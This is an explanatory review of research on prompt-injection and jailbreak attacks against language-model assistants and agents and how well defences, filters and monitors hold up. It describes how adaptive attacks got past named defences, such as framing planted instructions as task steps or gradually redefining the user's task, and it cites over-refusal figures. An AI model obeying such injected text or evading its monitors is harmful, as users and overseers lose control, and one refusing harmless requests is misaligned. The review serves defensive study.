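Prompting defences add wording around the user's request. Spotlighting marks off trusted text and tells the model to attend to it, while prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model keeps following it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The winning texts presented the attacker's action as a step needed to complete the user's task, so reminding the model of that task doesn't help against them. A third defence, RPO, uses optimised wording to make a model refuse harmful requests. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded against it 98% of the time, and those using gradient search succeeded 96% of the time.

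Some defences train the model itself to resist attacks. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to ignore planted instructions, succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo in its developers' tests, but the search reached 96%. Attacks on StruQ, another such model, succeeded in every case, usually by imitating the system-level instructions that the model had learned to obey. Circuit breakers, which Li and colleagues had tested a year earlier, also failed every time. Nasr and colleagues attribute these failures to training on attacks prepared in advance. The adversarial training that held up for image models used new attacks at every step.

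Filters leave the model unchanged and add a detector that screens its inputs or outputs. The team tested three small BERT-based classifiers (Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard) and Google's commercial Model Armor. The search got past PIGuard 71% of the time and the other three at least 90% of the time. Its texts resembled routine office notes and showed no sign of trying to override anyone's instructions, so a filter strict enough to block them would also block genuine notes.

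Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON runs the assistant twice, once with the user's real request and once with a dummy request to summarise the same material. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the user's request can't be the cause, so the material must contain an injection. The search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 even without any information about MELON, because some texts happened to work only in the real run. Given the paper and the code, it quickly found texts whose instructions applied only to the real task, and its success rate rose to 95%.

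Data Sentinel, the other defence of this kind, asks a checking model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the outside text. If the text has hijacked the checker, the checker fails to repeat the key. Data Sentinel's designers reported that it missed almost no attacks. But the reinforcement-learning attacker found texts that gradually redefined the user's task instead of replacing it. The checker still repeated the key, and the main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

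### What the defences added

The jump from 1% to over 95% overstates the effect of adapting the attack. A fixed attack gets one text per scenario, whereas a scenario counts as broken if any of the search's 800 queries works. The 1% also comes from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, which alone already held the fixed attack to 5%. It is fairer to compare each defence with no defence on the same model, as this table does. The first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the last is for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

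| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Search | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

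On Gemini, several defences hardly helped even against the fixed attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack scored 0% with every defence and also with none, so even a worthless defence would have appeared to give perfect protection in that test.

PIGuard did best on Gemini, but it roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the assistant completed. Spotlighting did not reduce that number and seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini. However, each figure comes from a single run over 80 scenarios, and results varied a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect that more runs would break GPT-5 Mini too.

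The contest, unlike the search, also measured the share of individual attempts that worked. On one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut that share from 11.1% to 0.4%, though people still produced 69 successful injections against MELON in total. With Spotlighting on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. The rise probably reflects who was trying and how much they had learned by then, since the defence is unlikely to make a model easier to attack. MELON therefore made attacks harder for people who type one attempt at a time, but it doesn't protect against a determined person or a program that can make hundreds of attempts.

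### People and programs since 2025

People beat the search in the 2025 contest. In November 2026, however, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues reported in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks written by people in a large public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Fixed attacks had already stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025.

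Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind had groups of AI agents search for new injections in 100 invented scenarios. They switched off Gemini's usual filters, so the results apply only to the model itself. When any of three older Gemini models wrote the attacks, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios. When Argon itself wrote them, the attacks succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within 320. The defending model was the same throughout, so its perfect score depended on the older models being weaker attackers.

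### Defences for web agents

Web agents are programs in which a model clicks and types on websites for a user. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested defences for two kinds of agent, one that sees only screenshots and one that also reads a list of the page's buttons and fields. They built mock pages with pop-ups that looked routine but led to a malicious download, a fake sign-in form or a request for permission. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action before any alarm.

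The adaptive attacker had a description of how each defence worked, but not its weights, and could try ten versions of each page. Its success rate averaged about 92% for both kinds of agent, across ten defence set-ups for the screenshot agent and eleven for the agent that also reads page elements. Most of this success did not require adaptation, since the same pages without it already averaged about 78% on the screenshot agent and 81% on the other. Three of the detectors never raised an alarm. Several of the defences had cut attacks to nearly zero on an older test, but the pop-ups in that test openly stated the malicious instruction, and the new pages did not.

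Adapting the attack made a large difference only where a defence had been working. SnapGuard, which raised nearly all its alarms because of a screenshot's visual complexity, held the unadapted attack to a 15.9% success rate on the agent that reads page elements, but the adapted attack succeeded 80.6% of the time. Against a method that shows the agent examples of safe behaviour, adaptation raised the attack's success rate on the screenshot agent from 36.9% to 69.8%.

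The team then tried to fix this by retraining one detector, WARD, on their attack pages. The retrained detector stopped every one of those attacks, but the rate at which it flagged harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one agent and 76.7% for the other. It had apparently learned to treat pop-ups in general as attacks. The team didn't run a new round of attacks against the retrained detector, so its success may not hold if the attacker adapts again.

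### How long the defences lasted

| Defence | Published | Broken | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking every stretch of a prompt | About August 2023 | October 2023 | About 2 months |
| Latent adversarial training | July 2024 | August 2024 | 1 month |
| StruQ | February 2024 | October 2025 | 20 months |
| Spotlighting | March 2024 | October 2025 | 19 months |
| Prompt sandwiching | October 2024 or earlier | October 2025 | 12 months or more |
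| PromptGuard (version 2) | April 2025 | October 2025 | 6 months |
| Data Sentinel | May 2025 | October 2025 | 5 months |
| MetaSecAlign | July 2025 | October 2025 | 3 months |
| PIGuard | July 2025 | October 2025 | 3 months |
| SnapGuard | April 2026 | November 2026 | 7 months |

The table uses the date of each attack paper, and someone may have found a weakness earlier. Seven of the ten defences have the same date because one team tested them together. StruQ's 20 months therefore measure the time until that team's paper, and are not evidence that StruQ was harder to break than MetaSecAlign.

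### How far the results reach

Nasr and colleagues' search needed little computing power, although they assume an attacker with plenty of it, who may not resemble real attackers. Successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence, and the search seldom gained much after 100 to 200 queries. The attackers in the web-agent test had only ten tries per page and wrote their attacks with an 8-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues' testers worked through a chat window and needed 15 minutes.

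The feedback is a stronger reason for doubt than the budget. The search received the assistant's responses and, against filters, the detector's confidence score as well. An attacker who hides instructions in an e-mail usually gets no feedback, but can practise on a similar system first. Zhang and colleagues took the pages they had tuned against one web agent and tested them, without further tuning, on two others with the same defences. On average, between 84% and 95% of the attacks worked.

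Nasr and colleagues also note that their success rates can't be used to rank the defences, because they kept each defence's original benchmark where they could. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several of the same defences on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On average, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had done best against fixed attacks, compared with the 71% to 96% that Nasr and colleagues found. Adapting the attack mattered in both tests, but the size of the effect differed. The tests used different models and attackers, and either difference could explain the gap.

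Most of the twelve defences came from academic papers, and companies rarely rely on a single defence. The data include a few pairs. The search beat MetaSecAlign on its own 96% of the time, compared with 82% when Model Armor was added and 64% when PIGuard was added. The second layer helped somewhat, though PIGuard again halved the number of ordinary tasks completed. A large company can combine far more defences than this, including classifiers retrained after each new jailbreak, account bans and staff who watch the traffic. The results are good evidence about single defences but much weaker evidence about such a system.

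Nasr and colleagues also left out one type of defence because their attack would nearly always have failed against it. In a plan-then-execute design, such as CaMeL, the assistant decides which actions to take before it reads any outside text, so instructions planted in that text can't add an action to the plan. This works for "send Anna my notes from today's meeting", but not for "do whatever Anna's e-mail asks", where the plan depends on the e-mail. Nasr and colleagues say such designs are not a panacea because they suit a limited range of tasks. But leaving them out makes published defences as a whole look weaker than they are.

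Other results from 2026 also favour controls outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks against nine set-ups meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The method carries over poorly to jailbreaks, because a filter can be given a password to look for but not a list of every dangerous answer.

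Some designers now run adaptive attacks on their own defences before publishing. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that its defence stopped 94% of fixed injections and 87% of adaptive ones. It also reports that no attack got past a separate, mathematically proved limit on which instructions carry authority, though only 12 of the adaptive attempts tested that limit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, studied detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal signals. An attacker with full access to the weights pushed the detection rate of one earlier detector almost to zero, while their own detector still caught 85%. Adaptive attacks are a better test than a fixed list, but many designers of image defences also wrote their own, and other researchers then found stronger ones,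 so 87% and 85% are best read as upper limits.

### Why results on closed models are hard to trust

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that nearly everything about attacks on language models is harder to define, solve and measure than it is for image classifiers, whose answers are either the right label or the wrong one. Their paper first appeared as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. When a leading conference published it in 2026, the title was *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

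"Harmful" has no formal definition, people from different backgrounds disagree about it, and benchmarks use it for very different things. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* points out that one widely used collection counts copyright violations as safety failures, although some developers never trained their models to avoid reproducing existing text. Such a model gets a poor robustness score for its normal behaviour, even without an attack.

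Researchers usually use a language model as a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues note that attackers can fool the judge too, and that a defence can score well by accident. If its output filter works much like the judge, it blocks exactly the answers that the judge would have marked as harmful. The defence then appears almost perfectly safe, because the test misses every harmful answer that both the filter and the judge overlook. Nasr and colleagues saw the opposite error. Their reinforcement-learning attacker earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed no real weakness, so they checked all the successful attacks by hand.

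Prompt injection is easier to score, because a log shows whether the assistant sent the e-mail. Kurakin and colleagues made the attacker's goal a harmless but unrelated action, such as getting the model to record a blood-pressure reading when the user asked it to book a tutor. A program can check whether the model took exactly that action, and nobody has to decide what counts as harm. But a model might obey a harmless stray instruction and still refuse a dangerous one, so the success rates don't directly measure the risk of real damage.

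Closed models make defences even harder to evaluate, because companies change them without notice and outsiders can't tell what they are testing. After Zou and colleagues published their suffixes, some of the closed models they had attacked became resistant. The 2025 paper on measurable objectives observes that nobody outside the companies can tell whether the models themselves had become more robust or a filter was detecting the suffixes. The two explanations lead to opposite predictions about the next attack. The judge may also be a closed model, so the way results are measured can change between studies.

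A good score against older attacks is weak evidence that a defence is strong. Kurakin and colleagues found that almost none of the adaptive attacks in the literature can be rerun on a new model, because their creators withheld the code or the attacking model for fear of misuse. The one reproducible public attack they found broke 2 of 80 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash with its normal protections. Their own, with a modest 25 queries each, broke 6. Withholding attack code is a reasonable precaution, but it keeps the strongest attacks out of the standard tests.

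The paper on measurable objectives predicted in early 2025 that outside researchers would break far fewer language-model defences than the fifty or more image defences they had broken, because the work costs too much. Eight months later, one team broke twelve language-model defences at once. But that team had the resources of three of the largest AI companies, so the prediction may still hold for everyone else. The university group that tested web agents used only small open-weight models.

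Rando and colleagues also consider objections to their view. One is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones, which looks like progress. They agree that this is generally true of ordinary attempts, but think that resistance to the best available attack has barely improved. Another objection is that researchers gave up artificial puzzles such as pixel limits to study real threats, and that messy measurements are an unavoidable result. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrations of real weaknesses are useful even when nobody can define the harm precisely, provided they aren't presented as scientific measurements.

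The paper on measurable objectives proposes narrower tasks with a clear answer, such as training a model to withhold a key and testing whether an attacker can extract it. It also asks companies to give researchers access to versions of their models that stay fixed for a guaranteed period. This would make results repeatable, but the fixed versions would lack the ongoing fixes that protect the live service. The paper also concedes that progress on simplified tests can give a false sense of security about the systems people use.

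## How well do deployed closed models hold up in 2026?

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tried the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies: Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI. It found universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini but none for the other two.

### The same attacks on four models

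Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 jailbreak techniques from papers, public code and online forums. They rewrote most of them, because companies block the exact wording of attacks already in circulation. Twenty-three techniques put the harmful request inside another kind of text, 21 add context or pressure, such as an appeal to authority, 17 disguise the text or turn it into an image, and six are fixed follow-up messages. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. They drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced attacker put together another 500 by hand.

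The attacks were tested on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber. Half ask for technical details with little legitimate use, and half state a harmful aim openly. Three automated judges had to agree that an answer complied, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in that domain.

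| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal on Grok in at least one domain, though the expert had not tuned them for any particular model. The expert and the random search did best on the same models and domains, so the expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that the random search had also found. A newer version was not always safer. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on the newer Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains.

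The $58 figure is FAR.AI's spending on random search against Grok divided by the 63 successes. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of a first success for someone who tries each attack on eight requests and pays for a full test only if it does well. The estimate accounts for near-duplicates, because a search is less likely to find one of ten versions of the same trick than one of ten separate tricks. The estimated cost is $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found nothing on either model.

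The two methods can give very different estimates. For cyber requests to Grok, the simple average in FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is $24, while the other estimate is $206. Both assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools. The dollar amounts are therefore rough, but the models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried.

The $14,200 figure for each of the two stronger models is a statistical lower limit, not the amount FAR.AI spent. If a universal jailbreak exists, the researchers are 95% confident that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least that much to find it. They give the same amount for biology on Grok and Gemini, so the figure probably depends more on the size of the test than on the strength of the model. When 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true share that would work could still be as high as about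 0.3%, or about 300,000 working attacks in a pool of 100 million.

The judges also missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks in a set of 600 hand-labelled answers and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures as successes. At those rates, an attack that really works on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% bar. In biology the judges missed a third of the jailbreaks, so even a perfect attack might fall short. This may partly explain the clean biology results on Grok 4.5 and Gemini, but not entirely, since Grok 4.3 failed in biology under the same judges. It probably doesn't explain the clean results for Anthropic and OpenAI, because people who checked 200 answers from those companies' earlier models found no successful jailbreaks.

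The test left out adaptive attacks, including Zou and colleagues' token search and the boundary-point method, because running a search against each live model would have cost too much. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health" in its launch post. A bad result is therefore stronger evidence than a good one. Every technique that worked on Grok or Gemini is of a type that other companies' models already resist, so better engineering could have stopped it.

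F5 (2026), a security company that ranks models monthly, also put Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last for security among the models it added in August. The gap matters because an attacker blocked by one company's filters can try another company's model. Strong filters on the best model still help if the weaker models lack the dangerous ability.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead measures resistance by how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reported finding one for every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

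AISI's report compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert jailbroke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI didn't name the systems, which may come from different companies, so the increase isn't necessarily one company's progress. It does show that a company can make a system much harder to jailbreak, though not impossible.

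Progress was much slower outside biology. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Companies often build extra monitoring for one subject and less for the others. Biology may also be easier to guard because fewer harmless questions resemble the dangerous ones. The institute found that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

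More capable models weren't reliably safer. AISI compared models' scores on a standard test of hard science questions with their resistance in a public attack competition, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it doesn't. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them, which fits FAR.AI's results.

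In spring 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI (2026) released with what it called "our strongest set of safeguards to date". The Decoder reported that the institute's testers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

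FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 in the week of 29 June and found no universal jailbreak. Its fixed attacks may have been weaker than the institute's, or OpenAI's updates may have helped. The six hours for cyber requests and the ten minutes that Davies gave for subjects outside biology come from different systems and perhaps different levels of access, so the difference between them is poor evidence of improvement.

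AISI values safeguards because they delay misuse, though it doesn't expect them to prevent all of it. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so other developers will eventually offer the same ability with weaker protection or none. Until then, governments and companies can prepare. In 2026 AISI estimated that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Even perfect safeguards on the best closed model might therefore delay cyberattackers by only about half a year.

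### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the month before the release, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards.

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart. It was responding to the report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities and, once, to demonstrate an exploit. The order barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using the models. According to Tom's Hardware, this included Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

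The dispute was over how much the bypass proved. Anthropic repeated the reported tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had bypassed only the safety margin, where Fable 5 blocks requests that are probably harmless, and had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

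This is good evidence that the Amazon report itself gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what the technique could have done on harder targets, because testing vulnerabilities that every model can find doesn't show what only the strongest model could do. The list of uses that Anthropic published after the model's return includes exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. By that standard, the filters let through something they should have stopped, even if it was of little use to an attacker.

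Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, they considered both versions extraordinarily strong. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, an AI Frontiers commentary co-written by one of the FAR.AI researchers, calls the Amazon finding an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak" and argues that limited jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk subjects. On that view, the finding could deserve a quick response even if it is narrow, but cutting off every user is much harder to justify.

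The government allowed Mythos 5 back for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier, which blocks more harmless requests than before. The classifier's success rate of over 99% is against an attack that Anthropic already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier stops variations. Anthropic thinks making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. As of 30 June, it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

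Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". Anthropic promised designated government bodies early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so they can test both before release. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* raised, among other uncertainties, the unsettled question of how the government should judge the next jailbreak.

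### Why GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed another

OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at about the same time. The company was also working with the government on "a repeatable process for future model releases", according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*.

Before the launch, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of security tasks that can take a model hundreds of steps. With the filters running but not blocking anything, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its ability. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it solved none.

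OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. Suppose a jailbreak has a 95% chance of getting past the filters at each step, and a single block ends the attempt. An attack of 100 steps then succeeds 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds about 61% of the time. A jailbreak that works well on single questions may therefore be nearly useless for a long attack, so one that keeps working through a long task is much more serious.

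The UK institute found jailbreaks of the more serious kind. OpenAI gave the institute's testers the exact wording of the rules and the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and told them immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. In every round of testing they found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, including some that kept the model working through long tasks such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. This often took only hours, and the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one before the launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

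A few weeks later GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything in FAR.AI's test. The two tests differed in almost every respect.

| | FAR.AI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,500 fixed combinations of known techniques | Attacks that experts developed against this system |
| What the attacker saw | The model's answers | Also the rules, the monitor's reasoning and the classifier labels |
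| When | Week of 13 July, on the released model | In several rounds, beginning before release |
| What counted as success | Answers to at least 75% of the requests in a domain | Help with many cyber requests, including long tasks |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | Found in every round |

A system can resist many ready-made attacks and still fail against people who study it and adapt. Li and colleagues found this with published defences in 2024, when patient testers broke models that automated attacks had barely affected. FAR.AI also tested the system after OpenAI had worked on the institute's findings, so OpenAI may already have closed some of the gaps that FAR.AI's attacks would have used.

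An outsider would probably need longer than the institute's testers did, because the testers had extra access. An ordinary attacker sees only that the system blocked an answer, not how close the attempt came, and may lose the account after repeated blocks. Nobody has published how much time the extra access saved. The access can't fully explain the testers' success, because OpenAI could presumably see at least as much during its own automated search, and the institute's experts still found jailbreaks that remained after that search.

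Hiring an expert could cost much less than the $14,200 that FAR.AI's table gives for searching at random. At $500 an hour, an invented but generous rate, the six hours that the institute needed for GPT-5.5 would cost $3,000. This comparison assumes that the expert could work without special access and without losing accounts.

OpenAI's own figures suggest that its cyber filters are weaker than its biology filters. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology conversations but only 80.6% of cyber ones. Sol itself responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology requests, slightly fewer than GPT-5.5's 95.8%, but it needlessly refused only 1.1% of harmless ones, down from 8.3%. These response figures cover the models alone, and the monitoring system would block some of the unsafe answers before a user saw them.

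### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

During the Fable 5 dispute, companies and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for a finding of no practical importance, to CJS-4, for a critical one. Each level is several times as serious as the one below, and a jailbreak's level depends on the sum of four scores.

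| Score | What raises it | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and types of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | The model does most of the work | The user needs great skill and many tries |
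| Discoverability | The technique is already public | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise the sum of the scores sets a minimum, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak exploits something that will take a long time to fix, or if it produces a single very dangerous result, such as a hidden flaw in widely used software.

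Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon finding would probably score zero as well. The scale builds in the argument Anthropic made during the dispute. That argument is reasonable, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools does little harm, but it makes the rating of one company's failure depend on its competitors. If another capable model is easy to jailbreak, attackers already have its abilities, so a bypass of the better-protected model counts for less. The rated severity of each new jailbreak could therefore fall while the overall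 danger rose.

The discoverability score has a similar weakness. A jailbreak that the UK institute keeps confidential would score zero on this measure, even if the institute's testers found it in an afternoon and a criminal group could do the same. The jailbreak could still reach a serious level if it scored high for breadth or capability gain.

FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks for cyber requests on Grok and Gemini would probably score fairly high for breadth, and high for discoverability because their building blocks are public. Their capability gain is unknown, because Timm and colleagues checked whether the answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would help an attacker do something new. The scale doesn't cover the jailbreaks they found for chemical, nuclear and explosive weapons.

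## Does the image-classifier record predict the pace for chat models?

For about a decade, image researchers published defences that other researchers broke, often within months. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, quote Nicholas Carlini, who helped break many of these defences, as saying "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". Researchers disagree about whether chat models will follow the same pattern.

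### The case for a repeat and the case against

In 2023, Zou and colleagues leaned towards expecting the image-classifier record to repeat with chat models. They noted that companies almost never use the best image defences, which need a lot of computing power, lower accuracy on ordinary pictures and usually stop only a narrow kind of attack. They saw the safety training of chat models as a similar repair, because companies first build a model that can produce harmful text and then train it to refuse. Given the image record, they thought researchers should consider "rigorous wholesale alternatives". One alternative would presumably be to keep the harmful ability out of the model from the start.

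Nasr and colleagues agree that the pattern has repeated. They consider language-model defences worse tested than image defences were ten years earlier, because designers now reuse old attack texts or run general-purpose attacks on small budgets. But they don't think defence is hopeless, and they call filters useful, though limited, because they stop careless attackers. They also think the contest now resembles ordinary computer security, where skilled people write a separate attack for each target.

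Jain and colleagues thought in 2023 that language might turn out differently from images, because filters had worked much better on text in their tests, attacks took far more computing, and companies kept their models' weights private. They noted that some image products already owed much of their security to hidden parameters, including Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID, which looks for copyrighted material in videos. Academic researchers had given such systems little attention because they preferred to test defences against white-box attackers.

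*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* mostly warns that chat models may repeat the image-classifier record, but it also adds another reason to expect a difference. A chat model returns text that a safety classifier can check for harmful content, whereas an image classifier returns only a label, such as "cat", which doesn't show whether an attack has taken place.

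### Comparing the two contests point by point

| | Image classifiers | Closed chat models | Who benefits from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attack | One to five gradient computations can be enough | 256,000 model runs for the 2023 token search, a few dozen calls when another model writes the prompts | The defender against token search, hardly anyone otherwise |
| Allowed change | Usually too small to notice | Anything the model accepts | The attacker |
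| Agreed benchmark | RobustBench since 2020 | Several, with different requests and judges | The attacker, because weak defences are harder to spot |
| Weights | The attacker usually has them | The company keeps them | The defender |
| Repair | A published defence stays as it is | The company can update filters and close accounts | The defender |
| Attackers' motive | Mostly research | Research, rewards and real misuse | The attacker |
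| Cost of a failure | A lower accuracy figure in a later paper | Possible harm to people, and sometimes a withdrawn product | Both, since each side has more reason to spend |

Image researchers limited how much an attacker could change a picture because a large enough change also changes which label is correct. Zou and colleagues argue that a chat model needs no such limit, since in theory no rewording should make it right to give a harmful answer. This holds for the most dangerous requests, but on borderline subjects an attacker can reword a question until it becomes one the company allows.

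The limit also let image researchers check their own tests, since any sound attack should succeed once they lift the limit. On chat models, even automated attacks with no limit on the text often fail, so a failure could mean either a strong defence or a weak attack.

The difficulty of token search protects a closed model less than it seemed to in 2023, because attackers have found easier methods that don't need the weights. Bans and fast updates protect it better, because each failed query risks a ban and an update can make a finished jailbreak useless.

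Motive affects how long a weak defence survives. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents can break published image defences. They explain that academics don't usually count breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to break eight, ten or thirteen at once. An image defence could therefore stand for months because nobody had a reason to attack it. By contrast, someone who jailbreaks a chat model can collect a reward from the company or use the answers.

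The consequences of failure give operators a strong reason to invest in defences. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, notes that the order against Claude Fable 5 was the first use of US export controls to restrict an AI model. Anthropic lost its best public model for almost three weeks because of one disputed jailbreak report. No designer of an image defence faced anything comparable. The UK institute's finding that safeguards depend mostly on a company's effort suggests that such pressure matters, though the pressure may also lead companies to block too much.

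### How the expectations of 2023 turned out

Schwinn and colleagues predicted an "impending" arms race over closed chat models and warned that designers would again test their defences badly. Both predictions came true. Companies and attackers have been responding to each other ever since, and most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025 had passed weak tests.

Zou and colleagues expected that getting past a detector and a model together would be as easy as getting past the model alone, as it had been with images. They were right about the small detectors that researchers published, but they underestimated the effort needed to beat the companies' own classifiers. The UK institute's automated attack got past two of those, but it needed hundreds of thousands of queries and accounts exempt from bans.

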